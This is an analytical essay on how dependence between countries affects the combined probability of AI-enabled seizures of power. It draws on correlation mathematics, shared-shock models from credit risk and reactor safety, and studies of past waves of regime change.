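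Suppose a seizure has a probability of 8% in country A and 5% in country B, and the chance of one in B is 20% given one in A. The chance of both is then 8% × 20% = 1.6%, so the chance of at least one is 8% + 5% − 1.6% = 11.4%. If the seizures were independent, the chance of one in B would stay at 5% given one in A, and the chance of at least one would be 12.6%. The conditional chance cannot exceed 62.5% (5% ÷ 8%), because the chance of both seizures cannot exceed the 5% chance of one in B.

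| Chance of B given A | At least one seizure | Seizures in both states |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 13.0% | 0% |
| 5% (independence) | 12.6% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 11.4% | 1.6% |
| 40% | 9.8% | 3.2% |
| 62.5% | 8.0% | 5.0% |

Dependence between countries affects the chance of two seizures of power far more than the chance of at least one. Raising the conditional chance of a second seizure from 5% to 20% lowers the chance of at least one by about a tenth but makes a double seizure four times as likely. Reporting only the chance of at least one would make this change look like a small improvement, even though a double seizure is the worse outcome.

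The conditional chance is how likely the forecaster would consider B after learning of A, whatever the reason. It might be 20% because a seizure in one state encourages imitators in the other (in which case the order and timing of the seizures matter), or because one cause makes both more likely. The identity holds either way, and it can also be used to find the chance of A given B. If the chance of both seizures is 1.6% and the chance of B is 5%, the chance of A given B is 1.6 ÷ 5, or 32%. A forecaster who finds 20% plausible but 32% far too high should revise at least one of the inputs.

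All of these comparisons keep P(A) and P(B) fixed, but evidence that leads a forecaster to expect dependence often changes these figures too. Suppose the 8% and 5% were estimated for a calm period, and a forecaster who allows for a sudden jump in AI capabilities raises them to 12% and 10%, with a 30% chance of B given A. The probability of A or B becomes 12% + 10% − 3.6% = 18.4%. Dependence keeps this below the 20.8% that independence would give with the new figures, but it is still well above the original 12.6%, which omitted the risk of a sudden jump.

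### What correlation means for rare events

Statisticians usually measure dependence with a correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to +1. For two yes/no events with probabilities p₁ and p₂, it is

ρ = (P(both) − p₁p₂) ÷ √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

The numerator is the covariance. It is exactly the amount by which the total for two states falls below the independence figure.

The correlation between two rare events cannot take every value between −1 and +1. The probability that both events occur is at most the smaller of p₁ and p₂, and at least the larger of zero and p₁ + p₂ − 1. *Temperature Anomalies and Climate Physical Risk in Portfolio Construction* (2026) puts these limits into the correlation formula to find the possible range. For two states with probabilities of 8% and 2%, the product p₁p₂ is 0.0016 and the denominator is 0.038. The lowest possible correlation is −0.0016 ÷ 0.038,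 or about −0.04, and the highest is (0.02 − 0.0016) ÷ 0.038, or about +0.48.

The lower figure is close to zero because two rare events hardly ever coincide even when they are independent, so ruling out any overlap changes little. The upper figure is below 1 because the 8% event must usually happen without the 2% event. *A Linear Relationship between Correlation and Cohen's Kappa for Binary Data* (2024) shows that a correlation of +1 requires equal probabilities, and a correlation of −1 requires probabilities that add up to 100%.

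A coefficient that looks moderate can therefore describe very strong dependence. If the correlation between these two states is 0.3, the chance of seizures in both is 1.3%. The riskier state then has a 65% chance of a seizure if the safer one has had one, compared with 8% overall. A correlation of −0.3 between them is impossible. Few people have a reliable sense of what a correlation of 0.3 means for events this rare, so it is easier to ask them for a conditional probability.

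Correlation can also raise one measure of risk while lowering another. The climate study measures the variance of a portfolio's exposure to extreme temperatures, treating each continent as either having an extreme event or not. Positive correlation between continents raises that variance because extreme events then tend to fall in the same months. For the same reason, it lowers the chance that at least one of two continents has an event.

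### More than two states

For two states with fixed individual probabilities, the aggregate probability is lower than it would be under independence whenever the two seizures are positively correlated. With three or more states, positive correlation between every pair does not guarantee a lower aggregate.

*Two Concepts of Positive Dependence* (Ahmed, Langberg and colleagues, 1978) gives an example that shows why. Applied to seizures, it has four equally likely futures. In three of them exactly one of states A, B and C has a seizure, a different state each time, and in the fourth all three do. Each state has a 50% chance of a seizure, and any two have seizures together with a 25% chance, as they would under independence. But every future contains a seizure, so the aggregate probability is 100%, while the independence formula gives 87.5%. Every pair becomes positively correlated if each single-seizure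 future instead has a probability of 24% and the triple seizure 28%. Each state's chance is then 52%, and any two have seizures together with a probability of 28%, above the 27% expected under independence. The aggregate is still 100%, compared with 89% from the formula.

The example works because the probabilities for each pair do not determine the probabilities for all three together. In the first version, learning that A had a seizure does not change B's chance of a seizure or C's, but it lowers the chance of a seizure in at least one of them from 75% to 50%.

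A stronger condition called association rules this out. The mathematicians Esary, Proschan and Walkup developed it at Boeing to study machines whose parts do not fail independently (*A Multivariate Notion of Association, with a Reliability Application*, 1966). Seizures of power in different states are associated if there is no negative correlation between any two statements that an extra seizure can make true but never false, such as "at least two states have a seizure" and "B or C has a seizure".

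Association is enough to settle the direction of the effect. The statements "A has a seizure" and "B or C has a seizure" cannot be negatively correlated, and so neither can their opposites. It follows that

P(none of the three) ≥ P(not A) × P(neither B nor C) ≥ P(not A) × P(not B) × P(not C)

The same step extends the result to any number of states. The chance of no seizure is at least as high as under independence, so the aggregate chance of at least one seizure is at most the independence figure. Esary and colleagues show that two events with a covariance of zero or more are associated, so the simpler covariance test is enough for two events.

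Forecasters cannot check association directly for events that have hardly ever happened, but they can judge whether the causes make it plausible. Independent causes count as associated, and so do any outcomes that can only become more likely as those causes strengthen. Association therefore holds if each shared cause pushes the risk in the same direction in all the states. It can fail if a cause has opposite effects in different states. For example, a war might unite one country behind its constitution but discredit the government of another.

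The exception matters little when the risks are small. Suppose three states each have a 5% risk of seizure. Each pair is independent, but whenever two states are seized, the third is too. The probability of at least one seizure is then 14.5%, compared with 14.3% from the independence formula, and no form of dependence could raise it above 15%.

Negative dependence can also raise the total probability of at least one seizure of power above the independence figure. Joag-Dev and Proschan's *Negative Association of Random Variables with Applications* covers the negative counterpart of association, under which the chance of no event is at most what independence implies, so the total is at least as high. One of its examples is sampling without replacement, where drawing one item makes the others less likely to be included. Seizures of power would behave similarly if one led other states to strengthen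 their own checks. The paper also describes models that combine positive and negative dependence. Leading AI states could be in that position if a seizure in one made its allies more vulnerable and its rivals more vigilant. The signs of the separate links would not then determine whether the total was above or below the independence figure, and a forecaster would have to directly estimate the chance of no seizure in any state.

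## What changes when all the states depend on the same unknown?

A forecaster can estimate the chance of no seizure in any state by sorting possible futures according to a factor that all the states share. Suppose the factor is whether AI capabilities jump suddenly during the window. Every state might face a high risk in the futures with a jump and a low risk in the others. Within either group, learning of a seizure in one state might not change the forecaster's estimate for the other states, because that estimate already accounts for whether a jump occurs.

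Statisticians call this conditional independence. The states are independent within each scenario, meaning each possible condition of the shared factor, but not overall. A forecaster applies the independence formula within each scenario and then averages the results, weighting each scenario by its probability:

P(at least one) = sum over scenarios of P(scenario) × [1 − (1 − p₁) × … × (1 − pₙ)]

Here p₁ to pₙ are the states' chances of a seizure in that scenario.

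Averaging over scenarios makes the states dependent. Seizures are more common in the high-risk scenario, so news of one is evidence for that scenario and raises the estimated chance of a seizure in every other state. The covariance between seizures in two states equals the covariance between their chances of a seizure across scenarios. It is positive if the shared factor moves both chances in the same direction and negative if it moves them in opposite directions. If one state's chance is the same in every scenario, the covariance is zero.

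### Shared factors in banking and reactor safety

Banks use this kind of model to estimate how many borrowers might default together. Vasicek (2002), in *Loan portfolio value*, worked out the distribution of losses on a large set of loans that share a single factor. In this one-factor model, the value of each borrower's assets depends partly on a common factor Y, which represents the economy, and partly on the borrower's own luck. A borrower defaults if its assets fall below a threshold. If p is the borrower's average chance of default, its chance for a given value of Y is

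p(Y) = Φ((Φ⁻¹(p) − √r × Y) ÷ √(1 − r))

Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability under the normal distribution, and r is the correlation between two borrowers' asset values. For rare defaults, r is larger than the correlation between the defaults themselves.

The same formula can describe seizures of power. If the average chance is 6.8% and r is 0.2, both invented for illustration, a state's chance is 4.8% when the shared factor is at its average, 25% when conditions are two standard deviations worse, and 0.4% when they are two standard deviations better. Bad conditions raise the risk by more than good conditions lower it, so an estimate made under average conditions is lower than the full probability, even without a distinct shock.

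Analysts using a frailty model cannot observe the shared factor directly, so they infer its level from whether defaults have been more or less frequent than the known causes predict. *Frailty Correlated Default* (Duffie, Eckner and colleagues, 2009) uses the American subprime mortgage crisis to show how easily a shared factor can go unnoticed. Most models of mortgage losses left out how well borrowers and brokers had documented the borrowers' finances. The documents turned out to be unreliable for many loans at once, and losses exceeded levels that rating agencies had considered very unlikely. By the time of the study, financial institutions had reported losses of about $800 billion.

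Nuclear engineers study common-cause failures, in which one cause, such as a design error or bad maintenance, disables several similar components. For sites with more than one reactor, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission separates events that affect every reactor at once, such as earthquakes, from events that begin at one reactor and may spread, such as internal fires. The first kind corresponds to a common shock and the second to possible contagion.

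Engineers can estimate some of this dependence from records of past failures. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model based on the share of past failure events in which exactly two components failed together, exactly three, and so on. For one type of pump failure, the estimated share with two failures is 1.1% overall but 3.5% when the cause is environmental, a category that includes fire and extreme temperatures. Nobody has a similar record of seizures in leading AI states, so forecasters have to reason from possible causes.

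This reasoning can also lead forecasters to overestimate how closely the states' risks are linked. NRC's *Common Cause Component Modeling and Treatment of Cross-Unit Common-Cause Failures* warns against applying figures estimated within a single reactor unit to equipment in different units, which is probably less closely linked. A forecaster would make a similar mistake by measuring how often neighbouring countries with similar institutions change regime together and assuming that the United States and China are as closely linked.

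### Five states and one shock

Suppose there is a 20% chance of a shock during the window, such as a war, an economic slump or a jump in AI capabilities. If the shock comes, each of five states has a 30% chance of a seizure. Otherwise, each has a 1% chance. These numbers are illustrative, and seizures in different states are independent within each scenario.

| | No shock | Shock | Average over both |
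|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the scenario | 80% | 20% | |
| Chance of a seizure in each state | 1% | 30% | 6.8% |
| Chance in at least one of the five | 4.9% | 83.2% | 20.6% |

Without the shock, the chance of at least one seizure is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%. With it, the chance is 1 − 0.70⁵, or 83.2%. Weighting these by 80% and 20% gives a true aggregate probability of 20.6%.

A forecaster who has only calm-period figures would use 1% for each state and, assuming the states are independent, arrive at 4.9%, less than a quarter of the true figure. Another forecaster might correctly estimate each state's full probability at 6.8%, also assume independence, and arrive at 29.7%, which is much too high.

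The 4.9% is too low because it leaves out the shock. Adding correlation could not correct it, since the total for five states at 1% each cannot exceed 5%. The single-country figures have to rise first, from 1% to 6.8%, which takes the total to 29.7%. Allowing for the fact that the states share the shock then lowers the total to 20.6%.

If a forecaster includes the shock for only one state, as they might with Davidson's 10%, the total will also be too low. In the example, assuming independence and using 6.8% for one state and 1% for each of the other four gives 10.5%, about half the true total.

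The total risk depends more on the chance of the shock than on the calm-period risk. Doubling the calm-period risk from 1% to 2% raises the total from 20.6% to 24.3%, whereas doubling the chance of the shock from 20% to 40% raises it to 36.2%. Forecasters' time is therefore better spent estimating the chance of the shock than refining the calm-period risk.

A shared shock also makes the number of states matter less. With ten such states instead of five, the chance of at least one seizure rises from 20.6% to 27.1%, whereas treating the ten as independent, with a 6.8% chance each, would give 50.6%. The extra states add little because the first five already have an 83% chance of at least one seizure if the shock comes, and every state is fairly safe if it doesn't. This weakens the dice-roll argument for alarming totals, since many of the rolls depend on the same event.

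### How many states are affected

The expected number of states with a seizure is 5 × 6.8%, or 0.34, whether the states share a shock or are independent. But the probabilities of particular numbers of affected states are very different in the two cases.

| States with a seizure | Shared shock | Independent, 6.8% each |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.4% | 70.3% |
| Exactly one | 11.0% | 25.7% |
| Two or more | 9.5% | 4.0% |
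| Three or more (included in the row above) | 3.3% | 0.3% |

Compared with independent risks, a shared shock makes it more likely that no state has a seizure. It also makes seizures in two or more states more than twice as likely, and seizures in three or more states more than ten times as likely. When at least one state has a seizure, the average number affected is 1.65, compared with 1.15 under independence.

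Learning of a seizure in one state therefore raises the estimated risk in the others. If state A has had one, the chance that the shock has occurred rises from 20% to 88%, because most seizures in A happen in futures with the shock. The chance of a seizure in state B rises from 6.8% to 26.6%, even though the correlation coefficient between A and B is only 0.21.

If the single-country figures are right, assuming independence overstates the chance of at least one seizure and understates the chance of several.

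### Can observed causes explain clustered defaults?

The five-state example assumes that the shock is the only thing the states have in common. In practice, a forecaster will list some shared causes and miss others, which leaves the states dependent even within each scenario. There are too few seizures in leading AI states to test a list of causes against, whereas corporate defaults provide hundreds of events.

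Companies tend to default in clusters. Das, Duffie and colleagues (2007) tested in *Common Failings* whether observed causes could explain this. They studied 2,770 American non-financial companies from 1979 to 2004, of which 495 defaulted. For each company and month, they estimated the hazard of default from four measures: how far the company's assets exceeded its debts, its recent share returns, the short-term interest rate and recent stock market returns. If these measures captured every cause of default the companies shared, defaults would be independent once the hazards were known.

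The test measures time on a clock that runs faster when defaults are more likely. One unit lasts until the companies' hazards add up to one expected default, so a unit is shorter in a recession than in a boom. If the observed causes explain all the clustering, defaults should arrive independently and at a steady average rate on this clock. The number of defaults in each equal interval should then follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean.

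The new clock removed much of the clustering. Das and colleagues measured the variance of the time between defaults, scaled so that independent defaults would give 0.89. It was 4.15 on the ordinary calendar and 1.17 on the new clock. But some clustering remained. In intervals with about eight expected defaults, the variance in the number of defaults should have been about 8 but was 14.9. In intervals with about ten, it was 20.1, twice what it should have been.

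Das and colleagues also estimated that an extra correlation of 1% to 4%, depending on the length of the interval, would reproduce the remaining clusters. Earlier estimates, made without first removing the effect of observed causes, were about 14% between companies in different sectors and 20% within a sector. These figures are all correlations between underlying normal variables, like r in Vasicek's model, but Das and colleagues call the comparison rough. On this evidence, observed causes account for most, but not all, of the dependence between defaults.

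An important weakness of their result is that a test of this kind can fail either because the companies share something else or because the hazards are wrong. Kramer and Löffler (2010), in *Corporate bond defaults are consistent with conditional independence*, repeated it on similar data with 414 defaults. More than half of the defaults fell around the 1st or 15th of the month, when many bonds have interest payments due, so they adjusted the estimates for this pattern. They also estimated each month's hazards using only information available at the time. With both changes, most of the tests no longer rejected conditional independence. They report that David Lando and Mads Stenbo Nielsen had reached a similar result by adding explanatory variables.

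Duffie and colleagues found strong evidence of a hidden shared factor whose effect on average default rates varied by a factor of two or more between its low and high points. Without that factor, the number of defaults in 1994 fell below the 1st percentile of their model's predictions, and the numbers in 1990 and 2001 fell above the 99.9th. In *Exploring the sources of default clustering*, Azizpour, Giesecke and Schwenkler (2018) concluded that observed and hidden factors were not enough to explain the clustering, and that one company's default also directly harmed others. Once they included this contagion, the remaining clustering was insignificant. In later comments in *Exploring the sources of loan default clustering using survival analysis with frailty*, Schwenkler called both the hidden factors and the links between companies critical.

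Researchers with hundreds of defaults and monthly measurements have therefore disagreed for years about whether clusters come from missing causes, contagion or poor estimates. Forecasters of seizures have no comparable measurements, and their lists of shared causes are probably less complete, so they should leave some room for dependence they cannot explain. The 1% to 4% figure applies to American companies, and there is no reason to expect the same figure for states.

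A forecaster could have a good record on coups in individual countries and still badly misjudge the chance of two at once. In the work by Duffie and colleagues, adding the hidden factor hardly improved predictions of which companies would default, but it greatly improved predictions of how many would.

Another difference is that banks use these models to estimate the chance of unusually many defaults, since at least one is almost certain among thousands of companies. Ignoring dependence makes that estimate too low. The credit risk warning that assuming independence understates danger therefore applies to the chance of seizures in several states, not to the chance of a seizure in at least one.

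### Shared ignorance

States can also be dependent in a forecast when no shock is involved. Suppose nobody knows how far AI raises the risk of a seizure anywhere. Either it makes little difference and each of five states has a 1% chance over the window, or it makes a large difference and each has a 19% chance. A forecaster considers the two equally likely, so each state's probability is 10%. These numbers are again illustrative, and they lead to three different totals:

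| Method | Chance in at least one of the five |
|---|---|
| Calculate the total for 1% and for 19%, then average the totals | 35% |
| Use the mean, 10%, for every state and assume independence | 41% |
| Use the geometric mean, 4.4%, for every state and assume independence | 20% |

The first method is correct. If the true figure is 1%, the total is 4.9%, and if it is 19%, the total is 65.1%. The two totals average 35%.

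Jensen's inequality explains why the other methods are wrong. If a curve becomes less steep as it rises, the average of its values at two points is lower than its value midway between them, and if it becomes steeper, the average is higher. The total for five states, 1 − (1 − p)⁵, becomes less steep as p rises, because a growing share of the added risk falls in futures that already have a seizure. Raising p from 1% to 10% adds 36 percentage points to the total, but raising it from 10% to 19% adds only 24, so the average of the totals at 1% and 19% is below the total at 10%.

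Using the geometric mean of 1% and 19% as the typical value gives a total that is too low. The geometric mean is √(1% × 19%), or 4.4%, which seems natural to someone who thinks in multiples because it is 4.4 times the low figure, and the high figure is 4.4 times the mean. On a scale of multiples, however, the curve for five states gets steeper as p rises to 20%, so Jensen's inequality works in the other direction. The 19% possibility contributes about 33 of the 35 percentage points, and the geometric mean gives it too little weight. A typical value also differs from the full single-country probability, and here it is less than half that probability.

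Nuclear engineers call this kind of dependence the state-of-knowledge correlation. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) illustrates it with two identical valves in a system that fails only if both valves fail to open. (A PRA is a probabilistic risk assessment.) Engineers estimate both failure rates from the same data, so if they are wrong about one valve, they are equally wrong about the other. The mean chance that a valve fails is 0.15%. Squaring that gives a 2.3-in-a-million chance that both fail, but averaging the squares over the possible failure rates gives 6 in a million, 2.7 times as high.

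With the same numbers, squaring the mean overstates the chance that at least one valve fails by only about a tenth of one per cent. In the five-state example, assuming that each state independently has a 10% chance of a seizure raises the estimated chance of at least one seizure from 35% to 41% and lowers the chance of two or more from 12% to 8%.

A simulation accounts for the shared unknown only if the forecaster draws the uncertain figure, either 1% or 19%, once in each simulated future and uses it for all five states. Drouin and colleagues recommend this method for components whose failure rates come from the same data. If the forecaster draws a separate figure for each state, the simulation treats the five figures as independent, and the answer goes back to 41%. Deng (2018) notes that when analysts ignore this dependence, called the state-of-knowledge correlation, the average from a simulation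 is about the same as the result from using the mean inputs.

An unknown fact can make states dependent in a forecast, even if the fact is fixed, because the probabilities describe what the forecaster knows. Whether AI greatly raises the risk already has an answer. A seizure in Beijing would not change that answer for Washington, but it would be evidence about what the answer is. Similarly, someone tossing a coin of unknown bias would expect another head after ten in a row, although no toss affects the next.

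In the example, a seizure in state A would raise the forecaster's confidence in the 19% figure from 50% to 95%, and the estimate for state B from 10% to 18.1%. If A had no seizure during the window, the estimate for B would fall to 9.1%. A forecaster who already knew the true figure would make neither revision and could treat the states as independent.

Duffie and colleagues measured how much this kind of ignorance can matter. They used three models to forecast the number of defaults over five years among 1,813 companies active in January 1998. Each company's individual risk was the same in all three models. In the first, every company had its own hidden factor, and there was a 1% chance of more than 150 defaults. In the second, all the companies started from the same unknown level of the hidden factor, but it then changed separately for each company. The 1% threshold rose to 204. When the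 companies shared the later changes as well, it rose to 265. The actual number of defaults was 195. Not knowing the factor's starting level, which was already fixed in January 1998, accounted for nearly half of the increase from 150 to 265.

Only some of this uncertainty would be common to all the leading states. How much AI helps someone take over a democracy may be a partly separate question from how much it helps a leader escape a ruling party's control. In the five-state example, the total would be 41% if the uncertainties were entirely separate, and between 35% and 41% if they were partly shared.

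Forecasters can also be unsure how severe a shared shock would be. In the earlier example with a 20% chance of a shock, suppose that each state's chance of a seizure after the shock is equally likely to be 10% or 50%, instead of being fixed at 30%. Each state's full probability is still 6.8%, but the chance of at least one seizure falls from 20.6% to 17.7%, because more of the risk is concentrated in the worst futures.

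A shock and shared ignorance have the same mathematics but call for different responses. Governments may be able to make a shock less likely or prepare for it. Research can reduce ignorance, and the estimates for all the states will then move together. If researchers established how far AI raises the risk, the 35% would become either 5% or 65%. A forecaster who publishes the 35% should also publish those two figures.

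## Did shared shocks cause past waves of regime change?

The shock in the five-state example raised each state's risk from 1% to 30%. Past regime changes offer some evidence on whether real shocks are that powerful, because they tend to cluster. Poland, Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, Hungary, Romania and Mongolia all became democracies between 1989 and 1991. Latin America and the Caribbean had twelve transitions to democracy between 1979 and 1986. In Europe between the world wars, democracies became dictatorships one after another. These clusters are good evidence that regime changes are not independent, but they don't show why.

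### Galton's problem

Either contagion or a common shock can produce a cluster of regime changes. When it starts to rain, people on a street open their umbrellas at the same time, and an observer who couldn't see the rain might think they were copying each other.

Galton's problem is the difficulty of telling whether societies copied one another or acted alike independently. In 1889 the statistician Francis Galton commented on a study that compared marriage and descent customs across many societies. He pointed out that the societies were not independent pieces of evidence if they had taken their customs from one another. Students of democratic waves risk the opposite mistake of seeing copying where similar countries acted alike on their own.

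The fall of communism in Eastern Europe shows how hard it is to tell a shared shock from change that spreads between countries. Gleditsch and Ward (2006), in *Diffusion and the International Context of Democratization*, cite the common view that political change in Poland and Hungary spurred change in Czechoslovakia and East Germany. Houle, Kayser and Xiang (2014), in *A Two-Step Theory and Test of Democratic Waves*, emphasize a shared cause, the end of the Brezhnev doctrine, under which the Soviet Union had threatened to invade if a communist government in the region was about to fall. When Mikhail Gorbachev abandoned the doctrine in 1988, every government that relied on the threat lost its protection at once. Both accounts may be right, and we can't distinguish them from the dates alone.

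The difference matters for the aggregate probability because a shock can cause the first seizure of power among the leading states, whereas spread can only follow an earlier one.

### Two steps from autocracy to democracy

Houle and colleagues tried to separate the effects of shared shocks from the spread of regime change between countries, using data on 125 autocracies from 1875 to 2004, about 5,500 country-years. The figures below come from the 2014 version of their paper. The published article, *Diffusion or Confusion?* (2016), reaches the same main conclusion and covers international political shocks as well as economic ones.

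A regime transition can be divided into two steps. First an authoritarian regime breaks down, and then either a democracy or a new autocracy replaces it. Breakdown here means that the leader lost power irregularly, for example in a coup, or that the country became a democracy. In an average year, an autocracy had a 7.8% chance of breaking down. Nearly a quarter of those that broke down became democracies.

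A separate regression covers each step. The second uses only cases where a regime had broken down, and corrects for these not being a random sample of autocracies. Both regressions include economic growth over the previous three years and the political regimes of a country's neighbours, defined as countries that share a border with it or lie within 400 miles by water.

Autocracies with weak or negative economic growth were more likely to break down, while having democratic neighbours, or neighbours that had just become democratic, made no detectable difference. But once an autocracy had fallen, its neighbours affected what replaced it. If half of them had turned democratic in the past year, the country had about a 50% chance of becoming a democracy, twice the average. This effect was short-lived and disappeared when Houle and colleagues measured changes among neighbours over two or three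 years.

This could still produce waves, because economic crises cluster. The table shows the share of autocracies in crisis, grouped by how many of their neighbours were also in crisis.

| Type of crisis | No neighbour in crisis | Some neighbours | All neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth below −2% | 8% | 41% | 68% |
| Drought | 8% | 30% | 72% |
| Banking or foreign-debt crisis | 7% | 32% | 43% |

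Autocrats need money to pay their supporters and security forces, so when several autocracies' economies fail at once, their regimes may fall at around the same time. Houle and colleagues' main example is Latin America, where governments had borrowed heavily in the 1970s. When the US Federal Reserve raised interest rates from 1979, many could no longer refinance their debts. The example doesn't fit perfectly, because four of the region's twelve transitions, in Bolivia, Brazil, Ecuador and Peru, came in 1979 and 1980, before the debt crisis broke out in Mexico in 1982.

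### How strong were the shocks?

The effect of an economic crisis on any one regime was modest. Houle and colleagues associate a severe contraction with about a 10% annual chance of breakdown, compared with an average of 7.8%. Their results for broader definitions of crisis, which include banking and debt crises, imply a rise from that average to roughly 11% or 13%, depending on the definition.

Shocks of this size create very little dependence between regimes' risks of breakdown. Suppose, for illustration, that two autocracies have crises in the same years, one year in five on average, and that each has a 12% chance of breakdown in a crisis year and a 7% chance in other years. Each then has an average risk of 8% a year. Learning that one has broken down raises the estimated risk for the other only to 8.5%. By comparison, news of one seizure in the five-state example raised the estimate for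 another state from 6.8% to 26.6%.

The true effect of a crisis could be larger, since growth figures for poor autocracies are unreliable and political trouble can itself depress growth. To address the second problem, Houle and colleagues isolated the changes in growth caused by rainfall, which politics cannot influence, in 113 autocracies after 1960. This made the estimated effect of growth on breakdown about 17 times as large. Taken literally, this estimate implies that one percentage point less growth would raise the annual chance of breakdown from 7.8% to about 14%, which is hard to believe. Drought may also bring down governments in other ways, for instance by making food scarce. The rainfall test is therefore better evidence that bad economic conditions endanger autocrats than it is of the size of the effect.

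The end of Soviet protection was a far stronger shock than a recession. It removed something a group of governments needed to survive, and most of them were gone within three years. To estimate how much dependence a shock creates, a forecaster therefore needs to know how much it multiplies each state's risk, as well as whether it reaches every state.

### Why other studies find that democracy spreads

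Gleditsch and Ward, by contrast, found that autocracies were more likely to become democracies when more of their neighbours were democracies. They estimated the yearly chance that an autocracy would become a democracy, and the reverse, mainly for 1951 to 1998 but also back to 1875. A typical autocracy with few democratic neighbours within 500 km had a chance below 1.5% a year of becoming a democracy. That chance rose above 10% when more than three-quarters of its neighbours were democracies, and was higher still if one of them had just become a democracy. These results held after they accounted for income, growth, civil war and the worldwide share of democracies.

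Daniel Brinks and Michael Coppedge also found diffusion in a 2006 study, *Diffusion Is No Illusion*. As Houle and colleagues summarize it, countries tend to move towards the average level of democracy among their neighbours.

Part of the disagreement comes from what each test measures. Brinks and Coppedge used the gap between a country's level of democracy and that of its neighbours, and Gleditsch and Ward used the share of neighbours that were democratic. Neither measure depends on when the neighbours became democratic. Mexico's transition in 2000 would count as evidence of spread because Mexico borders the United States, which had been a democracy for about two centuries. Such a constant influence cannot explain why many countries change in the same few years.

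Gleditsch and Ward also tested the effect of recent transitions in neighboring countries. But according to Houle and colleagues, that test links transitions in the same year, and two countries hit by the same shock would also be likely to change in the same year. Controlling for domestic conditions helps only with shocks that the controls capture. For example, Gleditsch and Ward had no measure of the withdrawal of Soviet protection, although they got similar results when they repeated the long-period analysis without the Eastern European countries.

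The two-step model explains another part of the disagreement. A study that treats the move from autocracy to democracy as a single event will find that democratic neighbours matter, even if they influence only what replaces an autocracy and not whether it breaks down.

However, Houle and colleagues' case against spread is weaker than they suggest. When they also treated the transition as a single event, the estimated effect of recent changes among neighbours was slightly larger than that of the share of democratic neighbours (0.65 against 0.50 on the same scale). The larger estimate was only marginally significant because its margin of error was more than twice as wide. They acknowledge in a footnote that the two effects are similar in size. Their data therefore leave the strength of spread uncertain and don't show that it is weak.

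The studies also disagree about shocks. Gleditsch and Ward found that growth had no effect on whether autocracies became democracies, and that swings in export and import prices were unrelated to regime change after 1965, though their price data were limited. Houle and colleagues found an effect of growth even in their single-event test, so the two-step model cannot explain the disagreement. They used average growth over three years and a different definition of democracy, and either could have changed the result.

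Gleditsch and Ward's article is more useful on democracies, which Houle and colleagues left out. Democracies with more democratic neighbours were less likely to break down. One sentence in the article says the opposite, but the article's estimates and regime coding imply a protective effect.

Waves of regime change may occur without an outside shock. Randahl (2025), in *Inexorable Force or Dying Wave?*, ran a thousand month-by-month simulations of the political history of every independent state from the 1790s to 2023, using the same rules throughout. Each month, a country's chance of changing its regime or its level of democracy depended on its own recent past and on recent changes in its region and the world. The model included no wars or recessions, yet the simulations produced about as many waves as the real record. A democratic decline like the present one was rare in the simulations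 but not implausible.

Randahl built spread into the model, so its success does not show that spread caused the real waves. He also estimated the strength of spread from actual history. If many countries responded separately to the Great Depression, he would have counted some of their responses as influence between them, and the simulation would have Galton's problem too.

### Sudden shifts in power among leading states

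Seva Gunitsky, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, argues in a 2014 article and a 2017 book, *Aftershocks*, that "hegemonic shocks", the sudden rise or fall of a great power, cause waves of regime change. In his account, more countries then adopt the rising power's type of regime, and fewer keep the declining power's type.

He proposes three mechanisms. A rising power can use coercion, as the Soviet Union did when it imposed communist rule on Eastern Europe in the late 1940s. It can also influence other countries by offering trade or aid, which he calls inducement. The main example is the Marshall Plan, through which the United States paid for much of Western Europe's recovery after 1945. The third mechanism is emulation, in which other countries copy a regime because it appears to succeed. Many European states copied democracy after the democracies won the First World War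 in 1918.

The book identifies shocks partly from an index of national power and traces their effects through case histories. Democracy spread after the First World War, and fascism spread in the 1930s. After the Second World War, democracy and communism spread in competition with each other, and democracy spread again when the Soviet Union declined. The democratic waves then partly receded because democracy had reached countries that lacked the conditions to sustain it.

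In *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 22* (Hyde, Edelstein and colleagues, 2019), a discussion of Gunitsky's book, Kyle Lascurettes questions two of the shocks. Germany recovered quickly from the Depression but never overtook the United States in power. The Soviet Union scored above the United States on the index in the mid-1980s, and its score fell mostly after 1989, when communist governments were already collapsing. The wave of regime change may therefore have caused much of the shift in power that is supposed to explain it. Gunitsky accepts that Soviet domestic reforms started the process but replies that the consequences resembled those of other shocks. The century had so few shocks that doubts about two of them weaken the pattern considerably.

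To check whether Gunitsky's shocks could account for their results, Houle and colleagues marked the years of his three pro-democratic shocks and repeated their analysis. Their findings on growth and neighbours did not change. Economic crises and shifts in power may both have contributed to the waves.

Gunitsky also says that his case studies concern how shocks affect states other than the great powers. Among the leading AI states, the theory therefore applies best to South Korea, Canada, France and the United Kingdom, which might adjust to a sudden change in the balance of power between the United States and China. It is much less informative about whether those two governments would each come under one person's control at the same time.

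### The interwar wave

The collapse of European democracies between the wars is the closest large historical parallel to the event being estimated, because small groups and individual leaders seized power from constitutional governments. Gunitsky attributes the fascist wave to the Depression, which discredited the American model, and to Nazi Germany's apparent success. At first, other states mostly admired Germany or sought its trade and support, and German coercion came later.

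This explanation fits the 1920s poorly. Coups in Bulgaria and Spain in 1923, Albania in 1924, Greece in 1925, Poland in 1926 and Yugoslavia in January 1929 all came before the Depression.

Kurt Weyland, another political scientist, gives more weight to what people concluded from dramatic events abroad. He argues that both rulers and their opponents overestimate how easily a success elsewhere can be repeated at home. The two most influential examples in interwar Europe were the Russian Revolution of 1917 and Benito Mussolini's takeover of Italy in 1922. The revolution inspired short-lived communist republics in Hungary and Bavaria in 1919, and it convinced many on the right that they had to take power before the communists did. Mussolini's takeover then showed them that they could do so without much of a fight.

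Møller, Skaaning and Tolstrup compared the two kinds of explanation in *International Influences and Democratic Regression in Interwar Europe* (2016). They studied Poland, Austria and Denmark closely and the rest of Europe more briefly. In Poland, Marshal Józef Piłsudski modelled his march on Warsaw on Mussolini's march on Rome and hoped to win without bloodshed, though he did not share Mussolini's ideology. The Spanish dictator Miguel Primo de Rivera called Mussolini his inspiration and teacher. Fear of fascism could also destroy a democracy. In Estonia in 1934, the conservative leader Konstantin Päts seized power to keep out a far-right movement that was doing well in elections.

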